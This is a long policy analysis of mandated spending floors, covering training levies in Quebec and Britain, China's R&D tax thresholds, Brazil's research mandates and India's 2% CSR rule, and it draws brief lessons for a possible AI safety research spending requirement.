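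It is also hard to say whether one change cancelled out the other, because the survey counted people, not hours or money. An employee who spent a week on a course counted the same as one whose supervisor explained a new machine for twenty minutes. If employers replaced courses with brief explanations, total training fell even though just as many people received some. But if employers had been sending people to courses only to satisfy the rule, workers may have lost nothing when the courses stopped.

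Two features of the data could have hidden part of the effect. The survey sampled workplaces, but the law applied to whole firms, so a small branch of a large company might look exempt when it was not. The government also announced its plans in June 2003, so some employers may have started adjusting that year, which would make the 2003 data a poor measure of behaviour under the old rule.

### The release of 2015

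The evidence on the second release is clearer. Savard and Blais (2020) examined it in *Rapport d'évaluation*, written for the Quebec ministry responsible for employment. They used two large surveys, covering 2014 and 2018, of organisations with payrolls of at least $250,000. Participation was compulsory, and 86% of the organisations selected for the second survey responded. The surveys defined training more broadly than Dostie's classroom category, as any organised activity with an aim. This included courses run by the employer's own staff but not casual learning from colleagues.

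The share of employers offering such training fell sharply in one group:

| Annual payroll | Status | 2014 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $250,000 to $499,999 | Exempt in both years | 38.7% | 40.9% |
| $500,000 to $999,999 | Exempt in both years | 54.5% | 51.8% |
| $1 million to $1,999,999 | Released in 2015 | 85.4% | 70.7% |
| $2 million or more | Covered in both years | 95.1% | 93.7% |

After adjusting for size, industry and other differences, Savard and Blais estimated that the release reduced the probability of offering training by 14 to 17 percentage points, equivalent to at least 1,400 of the about 10,300 released employers.

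They also compared employers close to each limit, since an employer with a payroll of $1.9 million has more in common with one at $2.1 million than with a large hospital. The estimated fall was about 14 points near the $2 million limit and 10 to 11.5 points near the $1 million limit. As a check, they looked for unexplained changes among employers just outside the released group and found no significant ones.

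The lower estimate is smaller partly because training also fell among employers with payrolls between $750,000 and $1 million, from 62.8% to 54.6%. These employers had been exempt since 2004, so the 2015 change did not apply to them. Perhaps they took the new exemption as a sign that training mattered less, which would be a signal effect. But training barely changed in the wider group with payrolls from $500,000 to $1 million, so the fall may be noise in a small sample.

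The study has three weaknesses. With only two surveys, it cannot show whether the groups were already diverging before 2015. It records only whether an employer offered any training, so it counts an employer that dropped its only training, a token half-day, but not one that cut ten courses to one. The ministry was also evaluating its own law. Still, a fall of this size in the released group, with little change in the groups above and below it, is strong evidence of a threshold effect.

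The employers that stopped offering training were mostly those with less obvious need for it. The share offering training fell by 8 percentage points among released employers that had recently introduced new technology or reorganised, and by 17 points among the others. It also fell more in service industries with fewer skilled workers (about 18 points) than in those with many (about 10 points). The threshold effect would produce this pattern, because an employer that values training for its own sake has less reason to stop when the charge disappears.

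### What released employers said

The surveys asked employers that offered no training for their reasons. In the released group, 57.3% of these employers said in 2018 that the law did not apply to them, up from 13.5% in 2014. The share that said they preferred informal training fell from 62.0% to 47.8%, which Savard and Blais took as evidence that released employers had not turned to informal training instead.

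That reading overlooks how much the group had grown. Employers without training made up 14.6% of the payroll band in 2014 and 29.3% in 2018. Measured against all employers in the band, the picture is different:

| Offered no training and gave this reason, % of all employers in the band | 2014 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| The law does not apply to us | 2.0 | 16.8 |
| We prefer informal training | 9.1 | 14.0 |
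| We have no need for training | 5.8 | 11.3 |

The share of employers that offered no organised training and said they preferred informal training rose by about 5 points, equal to a third of the total fall in training. Some employers may therefore have replaced formal with informal training in 2015 as well, which would bring the two studies' results closer together. Employers could give several reasons, so the rows overlap, and a stated preference for informal training does not prove that an employer provided more of it.

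The first row rose by almost exactly as much as the share of employers offering training fell. This fits a threshold effect but should not count as separate proof, because employers in this band could not truthfully say before 2015 that the law did not apply to them. Once they could, it was an easy answer to choose.

Another answer suggests a signal effect, or at least a lasting habit. In 2018, 32.2% of all employers that trained, or about 12,000 when scaled up to the whole population, gave complying with the law as one of their reasons. Only about 10,000 of the employers that trained were covered by the law, with payrolls of $2 million or more, so at least 2,000 cited a duty they did not have. The number would be higher if some covered employers left this reason out. Some of these exempt employers may have absorbed the idea that a responsible employer spends 1%, and others may not have noticed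 that the limit had changed. They were a small minority, about 7% or more of the exempt employers that trained.

Of the employers that provided training, 81.1% in 2014 and 83.4% in 2018 described it as part of their normal activities. The ministry sees this as a sign of an established training culture, and it may be one. But because only employers that still trained were asked, the share would also have risen if reluctant ones had stopped training after 2015, even if no employer had become more committed.

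### Large employers and the 1% rate

Large Quebec employers had little reason to respond to the charge. An industry representative told Canada's Parliament that companies such as Bombardier and Molson would spend well above 1% anyway, and objected mainly to the rules on what counted (openparliament.ca). Canadian HR Reporter's *Approaching its 15th anniversary, ‘one-per-cent training law’ seen as one more tax* reports that some multinationals based in Quebec spent 8% to 10% of payroll on training. These examples suggest that the official 1% did not become a ceiling for everyone. But employers and journalists chose them, and would not have chosen a company that had quietly cut its budget from 3% to 2%.

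*Quebec firms training more but not improving bottom line*, in Canadian HR Reporter, describes an early comparison by Robert Haccoun, a professor of human resources. He found that firms in Ontario consistently spent less in total on training than firms in Quebec, but that the higher spending had little effect on profits. The two provinces differ in many ways besides this law, and Quebec firms also had a stronger reason to record what they spent.

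In the latest review, *Étude rétrospective et prospective de la loi favorisant le développement*, Dostie, Dufour and Merrigan (2026) conclude that Quebec's law substantially raised the likelihood that employers offer training, and that the province has caught up with the others. They also find that the training subsidies used elsewhere in Canada have many administrative problems and don't clearly work better. However, they find no good theoretical reason to presume that Quebec firms would train much too little without the law. They decline to call the law effective, because nobody has established how it changes the mix of training or whether the training it encourages makes firms more productive.

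### Britain's pooled levies

Britain's Industrial Training Act 1964 let ministers create a training board for each industry. Each board charged employers in its industry a levy and paid grants to those whose training it approved. Smaller firms in particular complained about the cost and the forms. From 1973 the boards could exempt employers that already trained adequately, which brought the system closer to a train-or-pay scheme. The government abolished most of the boards in the early 1980s, but construction kept its own.

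The apprenticeship levy of 2017 revived the pooled approach. In England, each employer's payments go into its own account. Only employers with a pay bill above the £3 million allowance have to pay, which is about one in fifty.

Britain's levy creates a different incentive from a spending floor. An employer with a pay bill of £10 million, for example, owes 0.5% of the amount above £3 million, or £35,000 a year. If it already spends £20,000 on a course for new supervisors and can turn that course into an approved apprenticeship, it can pay for the course from its levy account and save the £20,000 without training any more supervisors. If the same employer were under Quebec's rule and had a training budget above £100,000, it would owe nothing and have no reason to change the course.

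The introduction of a levy intended to support apprenticeships coincided with a large and lasting fall in the number of people starting them in England. Starts fell from about 495,000 in the academic year 2016/17 to about 376,000 in 2017/18, a drop of 24%, and were about 340,000 in 2023/24. The levy was not the only cause. The government had also tightened the rules on what an apprenticeship must contain and asked employers that didn't pay the levy to contribute to training costs. Starts in 2016/17 may also have been unusually high because employers hurried to enrol people before the new system began.

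The kind of apprenticeship changed too. Higher apprenticeships, which are above the level of secondary school, grew from about 7% of starts before the levy to more than a third in 2023/24. Many of these, along with popular courses for team leaders, went to existing employees. This is consistent with the Fabian Society's report that employers relabelled existing management training as apprenticeships. It does not show how much was relabelled, because some employers may have used the money for management courses they would not otherwise have bought.

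The government has responded by changing what the levy can pay for. In August 2025 it cut the minimum length of an apprenticeship from twelve months to eight. Since January 2026 it has stopped funding most new master's-level apprenticeships for people aged 22 and over, which makes it harder to use the levy for senior staff. It also planned to let employers spend levy money on some short courses from April 2026. Shorter apprenticeships and short courses make it easier for employers to spend the money in their levy accounts, but they also increase the risk, which the Institute for Fiscal Studies warned of, that the levy will pay for training employers would have provided anyway.

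### Money, paperwork and attitudes

In all three places, what changed depended largely on the size of the firm. A spending floor of around 1% mainly affected smaller employers, since larger ones generally spent more than that already. In France, smaller employers were the group closest to the minimum, and in Quebec, the employers that stopped training after being released from the requirement were medium-sized ones with less need for it. Britain's levy mainly affected large employers, because only they pay it and have an account to use up.

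The form of training probably changed more than the amount spent on it. Dostie found that Quebec workplaces released from the levy did less classroom training and more on-the-job training. British employers had a reason to turn courses into apprenticeships. In both places the rules favoured training that officials could check. This hurts small firms most because they tend to train informally. A witness before Canada's Parliament argued that such firms end up paying the levy because governments cannot measure their training, according to openparliament.ca.

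The fall in Quebec after 2015 is hard to explain unless the charge had been keeping some employers in the training market. But neither Quebec study measured spending, and the employers that stopped training may have been providing very little. The French data cover spending but include no comparable group of firms released from the requirement. The size of the financial effect is therefore much less certain than its existence.

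The evidence for a change in attitudes is weakest. If two decades of Quebec's law had convinced employers that training was worthwhile, far fewer should have stopped within three years of being exempted. The best evidence that the law changed some attitudes is that some exempt employers still said they were complying.

Reviews of other countries suggest that employers' attitudes depend on how a levy is run. Smith and Billett advised Australia against another general levy and preferred levies for particular industries or regions. They thought employers would accept a levy if their industry had identified the need for it, it was independent of government, and those who paid could see where the money went and what it achieved. They thought a national levy could work if it had a narrow target, like Singapore's levy for low-paid and low-skilled workers. Their advice is stronger evidence about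 which levies employers will accept than about whether levies increase training.

Quebec is now trying to reduce paperwork instead of exempting more employers. In April 2026 its employment minister announced that the law would give more recognition to informal training by experienced colleagues, CTV News (2026) reported. Employers welcomed the plan, but the four main union federations feared that quality would fall and asked for a delay and a pilot project. The change would remove much of the reason to replace informal training with courses. It would also make relabelling easier, since experienced staff explain things to newer ones in almost any workplace, and an employer could reach 1% by recording this.

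The law's effects may soon be harder to assess. According to Ordre des CRHA (2026), Quebec's professional body for human resources, a bill before the province's legislature in March 2026 would have ended the duty to publish a report on the law every five years. The evaluation of the 2015 release was part of the work planned under that duty.

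## Required research shares in China and Brazil

A research project may lack the date, teacher and attendance list that show a training course took place, and it can fail even when everyone involved has worked honestly. Governments that require or reward research spending therefore rely heavily on what firms report. Economists have used China's tax records to estimate how much of the reported research was real. In Brazil, the law requires oil and electricity companies to pay for research, and auditors have traced where the electricity companies' money went.

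### China's tax threshold

China's InnoCom programme for high-technology enterprises lowers a firm's tax rate on profits if its research spending reaches a set share of its sales and it meets some other conditions. Taking part is voluntary, so the share is not a required minimum, and firms that do little research pay the ordinary rate. Before 2008 the share was 5% for every firm, and qualifying cut the tax rate from 33% to 15%. A reform in 2008 lowered the ordinary rate to 25% and replaced the single threshold with three: 6% of sales for small firms, 4% for medium-sized ones and 3% for large ones.

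The lower tax rate applies to all of a firm's profit, so crossing the threshold can be worth a lot. For example, a large firm with sales of 300 million yuan and a profit of 30 million saves 3 million yuan a year by qualifying. If it already spends 2.5% of sales on research, it needs to spend only another 1.5 million to reach 3%, and it gains even if the extra research is worthless. If it spends 1%, it needs to spend another 6 million, and it will go ahead only if the extra research returns at least half its cost.

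Unlike a firm under a pay-or-spend levy, a Chinese firm that stops at 2.9% gets no reward. InnoCom therefore gives the strongest incentive to firms just below the threshold and may not affect those far below it. A firm that misses the threshold also breaks no law, so a mandate at the same share might affect managers' sense of duty in a way that InnoCom does not.

InnoCom nevertheless gives the cleanest measurement of a threshold effect. The government told all firms that research mattered, but it set different thresholds for firms of different sizes and changed them in 2008. In *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) could check whether firms followed the threshold that applied to them. They had tax records for about 300,000 manufacturers a year from 2008 to 2011, with a breakdown of each firm's costs, and survey data for the two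 years before the reform.

### How firms gathered at the thresholds

Only 8% of the manufacturers reported any research, and half of those spent less than about 1.5% of sales on it. Yet in 2011 unusually many firms reported almost exactly the threshold for their size, which was 6% for small firms, 4% for medium-sized firms and 3% for large firms. No group clustered at another group's threshold. In 2006 and 2007, when the threshold was 5% for all firms, they clustered only at 5%.

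Foreign-owned companies provide the best evidence that money caused the clustering. Before 2008 they paid low tax rates, so they had little to gain from the programme, and the large ones did not cluster at 5%. After the reform removed their tax advantage, they clustered at 3%. If managers had taken the official share as a norm for a serious technology company, some of these firms should have clustered at 5% before the reform. Foreign managers may have cared less than Chinese ones about official norms, but the change in their behaviour is hard to explain without the tax.

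To estimate how much the programme raised research spending, Chen and colleagues had to work out what firms would have reported without it. They sorted firms into narrow bands by research share and counted the firms in each. They then fitted a smooth curve to the counts outside a window around the threshold and used it to estimate the counts inside the window. The real counts were lower than the curve just below the threshold and higher at it, as expected if firms had moved up to the threshold. The estimated effect is the difference between the average research share in the data and the average implied by the curve.

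| | Small firms | Medium firms | Large firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual sales, million yuan | under 50 | 50 to 200 | over 200 |
| Threshold from 2008, % of sales | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Rise in reported research, 2009 | 5% | 17% | 16% |
| Rise in reported research, 2011 | 10% | 17% | 25% |
| Firms within reach that did not move up, 2011 | 80% | 57% | 50% |

The rises apply only to firms inside the window, which for large firms in 2009 started at about 0.9% of sales. They are relative, so a 25% rise takes a firm from 2% of sales to 2.5%. The estimates for small firms in 2009 and medium-sized firms in 2011 are too imprecise to rule out zero effect.

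Many firms within reach of the tax cut did not take it. Besides spending enough on research, firms had to earn 60% of their sales from high-technology products, have graduates make up 30% of their staff and pass a special audit. A plain spending floor would not have these other conditions, so more firms might respond to it.

The method assumes that the programme affected only firms inside the window. It would therefore miss a signal that led every firm to do more research, because the whole curve would shift. The comparison of exempt and covered firms in Quebec would also miss such a signal. The method shows little about levelling down, since Chen and colleagues model only firms that move up from below. The main result does not seem to depend on the fitted curve, because they got similar estimates when they took the curve's shape from large foreign firms before 2008, which had little reason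 to respond to the programme.

### How much of the research was real

Chinese accounting rules made it possible to estimate how much of the extra research was relabelled, which the clusters alone cannot show. Firms record research as one kind of administrative expense, alongside office salaries, business travel and equipment. If a firm relabels part of its travel bill as research, its reported research spending rises and its other administrative costs fall by the same amount.

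Those other costs dropped suddenly at each threshold, by 0.8% of sales at large firms, 1.3% at medium-sized firms and 1.4% at small ones. The drop at large firms equals about a quarter of the research spending they needed to qualify. Chen and colleagues found no such drop when they tested one size group at another group's threshold. They also found no sign that firms understated their sales to raise their research share, or overstated them to qualify for a lower threshold. Sales are harder to falsify because China's value-added tax gives the authorities invoices from a firm's business partners.

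The drop does not prove that firms cheated, since some may have started keeping better records and found research they had previously filed under administration. Its size also does not directly measure the amount relabelled, because firms that qualify differ from those that do not. Chen and colleagues therefore built a model in which each firm decides how much research to do, how much other spending to report as research, and whether to qualify. They fitted it to large firms, which do more than 80% of the research.

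In the model, firms that respond to the programme relabel 24.2% of the research they report. The share ranges from 4.3% at the tenth percentile to 42.3% at the ninetieth and is highest among firms with few good research opportunities. The expected cost of relabelling is low for small exaggerations but rises steeply as a firm relabels more. The estimates changed little when Chen and colleagues assumed that a quarter of the drop in administrative costs came from real changes in spending.

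The 24.2% is a share of all the research these firms report. Relabelling's share of the *increase* must be larger, because most of the firms would have done some research anyway. The model's other results give a rough estimate of that share. A large firm that reports research spending of 3% of sales and relabels 24.2% of it really spends about 2.27%. The median firm's real research rose by 16.4%, so without the programme this firm would have spent about 1.95%. Its reported research rises by 1.05 percentage points, and about 0.73 points of that, or 70%, is relabelling. The exact figure is unreliable because the calculation mixes an average with a median. But relabelling makes up more than half of the increase if real research rose by anything from 10.4% to 29.0%, the range that covers the middle 80% of firms.

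Doubling a firm's real research would raise its productivity by 9%, which is within the range found by earlier studies, mostly in richer countries. The programme increased real research by much less than doubling it, so average productivity in the affected range rose by only 0.8%.

Whether the programme was worth its cost depends on how much other firms benefit. If they gain nothing, it makes society slightly worse off, almost entirely because firms spend resources on certification and relabelling. It breaks even if doubling research at all firms that do any would raise each firm's productivity by a further 6.9% through what it learns from the others. Chen and colleagues cite estimates of about 20% from other studies, so the programme may well have been worthwhile despite the relabelling.

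They also used the model to simulate other rules. A larger tax cut produced more real research, but relabelling grew faster. With a 6% threshold, for example, lowering the special tax rate from 21% to 10% raised the relabelled share of the total by almost ten percentage points. Lowering the threshold from 3% to 2% brought in firms with much poorer research opportunities. A 6% threshold with a slightly smaller tax cut produced about as much real research as the existing rules and cost the government less. Part of this advantage comes from letting weak firms stay out, which a mandatory floor would not allow.

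### Brazil's oil clause

Brazil's oil companies have had to pay for research since 1998, under a clause in their contracts with the state. *The RD&I Clause in the Oil and Natural Gas Industry* (2024), a briefing from the industry association IBP, puts the requirement at 1% of gross revenue. In concession contracts, according to TB Petroleum's *ANP initiates consultation on revision of the technical regulation*, the requirement covers only revenue from fields that pay Special Participation, an extra charge on very productive or profitable fields. Production-sharing contracts also set 1%, and a third type, the transfer of rights, sets 0.5%.

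A company with a productive field that has gross revenue of 10 billion reais a year would thus have to spend 100 million reais on research. Once this requirement applies, the company cannot reduce the amount by reporting higher costs, as it could if the amount were based on profit.

Brazil's oil regulator decides which spending counts. According to Mayer Brown's *Brazil Energy Journal* (2022), companies divide the money among three kinds of recipient: the company itself or its affiliates, accredited research institutions, and other Brazilian companies. Paying outsiders limits relabelling, because a company cannot pass off its own office costs as a payment to a university, but it could still pay the university for work it would have bought anyway.

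Some of the money has gone to projects that an oil company would probably not have chosen. TB Petroleum's *Geological Studies* reports that Petrobras, the state-controlled oil company, and the Brazilian Geological Service were about to seek bids for a scientific and cultural centre in Rio de Janeiro costing about 200 million reais. Petrobras would have had little commercial reason to build the centre for a public agency, so the spending is probably additional. Officials can easily verify that the building exists, but will find it much harder to tell whether its research justifies the cost.

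### Brazil's electricity companies

Electricity companies have a similar duty. Congresso Nacional's *Lei nº 9.991, de 24 de julho de 2000* (2000) originally required electricity distributors to spend at least 0.75% of their net operating revenue on research and 0.25% on energy efficiency. Congress later lowered the research share to 0.5%, with a return to 0.75% planned for 2023. Companies that generate or transmit electricity must put 1% toward research, except those that produce only wind, solar or biomass power.

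Only part of this duty is a spending floor. Companies spend 40% of the research money on their own projects, under rules set by ANEEL, the electricity regulator. They pay another 40% to a national science fund and 20% to the energy ministry. A distributor with revenue of 1 billion reais and a 0.5% rate would spend 2 million on its own research and pay 3 million to the fund and the ministry. Consumers pay for all of this through their electricity bills, so a company loses little if a project turns out to be useless.

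Brazil's federal audit court, the TCU, examined what happened to the 14.6 billion reais due between 2011 and 2019. It found that the ministry and the science fund, which received the government's part, together spent less than 3% of it on electricity research. The ministry spent 2.3% of its money on that research and left the rest unspent to improve the government's budget balance. The science fund spent most of its money on other programmes or left it unspent. The court's yearly figures for the science fund do not match its totals and suggest that the fund's share was nearer 5%, which is still small.

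The companies' own spending looks much better:

| Companies' own projects, million reais | Due | Spent | Spent as % of due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 to 2017 | 3,443 | 3,375 | 98% |
| 2018 and 2019 | 1,322 | 1,874 | 142% |
| Total | 4,765 | 5,249 | 110% |

Companies were mostly making up for earlier underspending, which is why the total seems to show them spending more than the law required. They had spent far too little before 2011, and they also had to put the interest on the unspent money into research. By the end of 2019 they still had 3.1 billion reais to spend, 1.7 billion of it overdue. The figures leave out research that companies paid for outside the official programme, so some may have done more on their own, but the official spending gives no sign that the law made them want to do more research.

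The backlog also shows that the original penalty was weak. A company that delayed its research owed the same sum plus interest at Brazil's benchmark rate, and it could use the money in the meantime, so waiting cost it little. In 2016 ANEEL made companies liable to penalties if they held more than two years' worth of required spending, and gave them four years to clear the accumulated interest. Spending rose by 57% in 2018. The timing fits a threshold effect, with a delay while companies set up projects, although a single jump in a national total could have other causes. The backlog still kept growing in 2018 and 2019.

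During the pandemic the government diverted part of this money to hold down electricity bills. ANEEL ordered companies to hand over 1.75 billion reais of unspent research and efficiency money in 2021. The law also allowed the government to take up to 30% of new funds until the end of 2025. Consumers had paid for the research through their bills, so the diversion returned some of their money instead of spending it on research.

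### What the electricity money bought

ANEEL reported that over twelve years the companies' projects had involved about 10,000 researchers and led to about 4,900 scientific and technical papers, 1,637 postgraduate qualifications and 345 applications for patents and similar rights. These figures show that much of the money paid for genuine research, but not whether the research made electricity cheaper or more reliable, or whether companies would have paid for some of it anyway.

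Few projects came close to producing something a company could sell. ANEEL's presentation to Congress, *Programa de Pesquisa e Desenvolvimento*, gives a breakdown of a sample of 436 projects. About half were applied research, a third were experimental development, and only about 12% were in the two stages closest to full production. This makes the value of the work harder to judge, but it does not necessarily mean the projects failed, because early research is what companies are most likely to neglect without a requirement.

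Staff at ANEEL, Brazil's electricity regulator, scored each finished project from 1 to 5 for originality, usefulness, relevance and reasonable cost. If the overall score was below 3, they could refuse to count some of the spending toward the legal minimum. However, about a dozen people handled this work and all the energy-efficiency projects, and they managed a portfolio of about 6,000 research projects in a spreadsheet. In 2019 ANEEL's internal auditors found that one official had carried out 88% of the evaluations, though the agency had fixed this by the time the TCU, Brazil's federal audit court, did its own audit. The TCU examined 60 project files and found that at least four lacked the document explaining the score.

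The TCU did not estimate how much money went to projects of little value. It would have had trouble doing so, because ANEEL's two performance measures counted only how many products companies put to use and how many had commercial potential. Outsiders could not check either, because the results of the projects were not available to the public, according to the TCU's summary of the audit. The scoring system may also have encouraged cautious projects, since a company that fears losing credit for its spending has good reason to choose work that a busy official will recognise as research.

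The auditors praised ANEEL's "strategic calls", in which the agency named a problem that mattered to the whole industry and companies proposed projects to address it. These calls gave companies less freedom to choose convenient research, while leaving the work with people who understood the electricity system.

### Checking research from outside

Relabelling would be harder to detect under a spending floor for AI safety research. Chinese firms relabelled administrative costs as research, which an expert could recognise. An AI developer would be more likely to relabel research that makes its systems more capable, which often looks much like safety research.

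A regulator also could not detect relabelling the way Chen and colleagues did. They compared average costs across thousands of firms, a method that does not identify the firms that relabelled. A floor for leading AI developers might cover ten companies, far too few to distinguish a cluster or a drop in costs from chance, so the regulator would have to examine individual projects.

With so few companies, however, the government could examine each one closely. Chen and colleagues argue that InnoCom limited relabelling partly because officials audited only the relatively few firms that applied, rather than every firm that did research. In their model, an ordinary tax credit for research is cheaper than InnoCom if the government can hold relabelling below about 14% of reported research, but more expensive at the level of relabelling they found. A dozen specialists could not keep up with Brazil's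 6,000 projects, but they could learn a good deal about the safety work of ten developers, provided the developers had to show them the results.

Raising the penalty would not replace this scrutiny. If AI developers responded as Chinese manufacturers do in the model, a heavier penalty would increase both real safety research and relabelling. The developers with the fewest good ideas for safety research would relabel the most.

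Brazil's experience also weakens the case for a common fund for exploratory safety research, although such a fund would prevent developers from relabeling other work as safety research. The law required Brazil's government to spend its share on electricity research, but the government used nearly all of it for other purposes. The companies were slow and chose many of their own projects, yet most of the electricity research done under the law was theirs. Requiring developers to pay outside researchers directly, as the oil clause allows, would keep the money out of the government's budget, but the researchers would still need access to the developers' systems for much of the work.

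Success is also harder to measure in safety research. Chen and colleagues could check whether firms that did more real research became more productive, but successful safety research often results only in accidents that don't happen, which nobody can count. A regulator would be tempted to count papers and staff instead, as Brazil did, and developers would have a reason to produce whatever it counted.

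## India's 2% rule for corporate social spending

Since April 2014, Indian law has set 2% of profit as the amount larger companies should spend on schools, clinics and other social projects, known as corporate social responsibility (CSR). At first, a company that spent less only had to give a reason. Since January 2021, it has had to hand over the unspent money, and it faces a penalty if it doesn't. The early years therefore show how companies respond to an official figure with almost no sanction behind it. They also provide the best-known evidence that a legal minimum can lead generous companies to spend less.

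### What section 135 requires

Section 135 of the Companies Act 2013 applies to any company with a net worth of at least 5 billion rupees, turnover of at least 10 billion rupees, or net profit of at least 50 million rupees (about US$770,000 at the time). The profit test brings in the most companies. Dharmapala and Khanna (2016), in *The Impact of Mandated Corporate Social Responsibility*, estimate that the profit limit is roughly the profit of the median listed company, while only about a quarter of companies reach the other two limits. The section originally covered companies that passed a test in "any financial year" (Indian Kanoon, *Section 135 in The Companies Act, 2013*). The current text applies the tests only to the preceding year, so a company that shrinks can leave the scheme.

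A covered company must spend at least 2% of its average net profit over the three preceding years on corporate social responsibility (CSR). If it earned 40, 60 and 80 million rupees, the average is 60 million and it must spend 1.2 million. Kumar (2025), in *CSR spending of 183 CPSEs surged 31% to record ₹6,437 crore*, reports that CSR spending by 183 state-owned companies rose 31% in the year to March 2025 while their profits fell 9.6%. Averaging makes the requirement lag behind profits, which may partly explain the difference.

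Eligible activities include education, health, poverty relief, the environment, the arts, gender equality and technology incubators at government academic institutions. Companies cannot count normal business costs, projects for their own employees, gifts to political parties or anything done outside India. These exclusions prevent the most obvious relabelling of other spending as CSR, but the eligible categories are so broad that a company could count most of the charitable giving it already did. The board must set up a CSR committee with three directors, at least one of them independent.

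The government first planned to make the spending compulsory. Newspapers reported the plan in August 2010, business groups objected, and by December officials were moving to a "comply or explain" rule. This rule allowed a company to spend less than 2%, or nothing, if its board published a reason. A company that neither spent nor explained risked a fine of 10,000 rupees (about $150) for the first day and 1,000 rupees for each further day.

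The law did not make clear what counted as an acceptable reason. Dharmapala and Khanna read the first-year reports of 53 of the largest companies and found that about a third had spent 2% or more, while nearly all the others gave an explanation. Most explanations were weak, such as that the rule was new or that the company had not found enough worthy causes in time. Some companies promised to make up the shortfall later.

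A company that missed the figure had to do little more than add a paragraph to its annual report, so the threshold alone would have changed spending very little. A large response would have to come from the signal or from the duty to disclose.

### Unspent money and penalties since 2021

The new regime took effect on 22 January 2021, according to Conventus Law (2021). If unspent money belongs to a continuing project, the company moves it to a special bank account and has three years to spend it. Otherwise, within six months, the company must pay the money into an officially listed fund, such as the Prime Minister's National Relief Fund.

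A company that fails to hand over the money owes a penalty of twice the amount or 10 million rupees, whichever is less. Each responsible officer owes a tenth of the amount or 200,000 rupees, whichever is less. Parliament voted in 2019 for prison terms of up to three years but replaced them with these penalties before either version took effect.

The cap makes the penalty weakest for the companies with the most to spend. A company that keeps 4 million rupees it was required to spend risks a penalty of 8 million, while one that keeps 1 billion risks only 10 million, or 1% of the sum. Something else would have to deter a large company, such as bad publicity, penalties on its officers or the government's power to give it directions.

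Parliament also let companies count spending above 2% toward the requirement in later years, much as Australia did with its training minimum in 1994. A company that spends less than 2% in a given year may therefore be complying fully.

### How much spending rose

Most companies did not have to disclose CSR spending before the law came into force, so the law's effect is hard to measure. Dharmapala and Khanna used a database of listed companies in which only 893 of 4,628 had a CSR figure for the year to March 2014. They treated the missing figures as zeros and compared companies that passed at least one of the size tests with companies that passed none, from 2012 to 2015.

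CSR spending at covered companies rose by about 6 million rupees relative to companies the rule did not cover, or about 9% of the average among companies that had reported any CSR in 2014. The probability that a covered company reported some CSR rose by 33 percentage points. Among covered companies with profits of up to 100 million rupees, it rose by only about 5 points, although just 8% of them had reported any before.

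Changed reporting could account for a good part of the 33 points, because disclosure became compulsory in the same year as the spending rule. A company that had funded a village school for a decade without reporting it would appear to have started CSR in 2015. Dharmapala and Khanna repeated the spending comparison using only figures that companies had actually reported, and found a larger rise of 9.7 million rupees. This avoids counting unreported spending as zero, but it limits the sample to companies that had chosen to publish their figures. They also compared companies just above and just below the profit test in 2015. Those above it spent about 2.7 million rupees more, but so few companies near the limit reported any CSR that a handful could have produced the result. Spending very probably rose, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

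Some of the money may have come out of advertising. The share of covered companies that advertised fell relative to companies the law didn't cover, though the fall was not statistically significant among smaller companies. Dharmapala and Khanna infer that CSR and advertising partly replace each other, since both buy goodwill. Rajgopal and Tantri (2023), in *Does a Government Mandate Crowd Out Voluntary Corporate Social Responsibility?*, found that advertising rose among companies that had done CSR voluntarily before the law. The two findings are compatible, because a company new to CSR could cut advertising now that it had another way to buy goodwill, while one that had stood out through its CSR might need more advertising once its competitors had CSR programmes too.

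### The companies that cut back

The data are better for the 100 largest companies, because the securities regulator made them publish their CSR spending a year before the law took effect. Dharmapala and Khanna found complete figures for 55 that made a profit in both years:

| | Below 2% in 2014 (45 companies) | At or above 2% in 2014 (10 companies) |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of profit, year to March 2014 | 0.8% | 2.7% |
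| Average share of profit, year to March 2015 | 1.5% | 2.2% |
| Total spending, year to March 2014 | 14.1 billion rupees | 16.4 billion rupees |
| Total spending, year to March 2015 | 22.6 billion rupees | 13.0 billion rupees |

Ten companies had supplied more than half of the money, and their cuts offset 40% of what the other 45 added. Total spending still rose by about 16%, because 2% was far above what most of these companies had been spending. The high spenders cut roughly two thirds of their spending above 2%, and the low spenders closed a little over half of their gap to 2%. Both groups moved toward 2%, as one would expect if managers treated it as the normal amount.

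The fall in spending might also be mean reversion. A company that finished building a hospital in 2014 would have spent less in 2015 under any law. Dharmapala and Khanna tested this by looking at companies that had spent between 1% and 2%. The 2014 average was 1.15%, so if companies had been drifting back towards it, this group should have cut its spending. Instead, the group spent 0.4 percentage points more. However, the law was pushing these companies to spend more, which could have hidden any drift. The test also provides little evidence about the ten companies at the top, where an unusual year is most likely.

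The pattern of spending in 2015 is more persuasive. The share of profit that companies spent varied widely in 2014, but a year later there was a large spike at 2%, apparently made up of companies that had spent more than that and companies that had spent less. Drift alone wouldn't be expected to produce a spike at the legal minimum. But with 45 low spenders and only ten high ones, most of the spike probably came from below.

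High spenders' social spending fell as a share of profits, but only partly because profits grew. After Dharmapala and Khanna adjusted for profit growth, the decline shrank from 0.47 to 0.38 percentage points. The firms' spending in rupees also fell by a fifth, which profit growth cannot explain.

Changes in reporting are harder to rule out. A company may have used a loose definition of CSR in 2014 and the Act's definition in 2015, dropping projects for employees or projects abroad from its total. Its reported spending would then fall even if it did the same things in both years. Companies that had documented enough projects to reach 2% also had little reason to document more, since the law at the time gave no credit for spending above 2%.

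In a later study, Rajgopal and Tantri also found that companies with voluntary CSR programmes reduced their spending after the law. Tantri (2023), in *How A Mandate Shrunk India Inc's Voluntary Philanthropy*, describes a five-year horizon, which makes it less likely that the reduction was a one-year accident. Columbia Business School quotes Rajgopal's explanation that people "start doing the bare minimum". Together the two studies make a good case that levelling down happened, and they are stronger evidence than the narrower range of training spending among Australian metal manufacturers. The size of the effect is much less certain, because the clearest figures come from ten companies without a comparison group.

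Dharmapala and Khanna suggest three reasons for the cuts. The statute may have made 2% a natural stopping point, or compulsion may have weakened managers' own wish to give. It may also have become more expensive for good companies to stand out from competitors. Suppose good companies used to spend 4% and others nothing, so customers could tell them apart. Once the others spend 2%, a good company might need to spend 8% to stand out as clearly, and it may decide that this is not worth the money.

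The rise in advertising among former voluntary spenders fits this third account best. If this account is right, telling companies that 2% is only a minimum would not prevent the cuts, because the leading spenders would be reacting to what their competitors spend. Any floor that raised spending among the lowest spenders would then reduce what the leaders gain from exceeding it.

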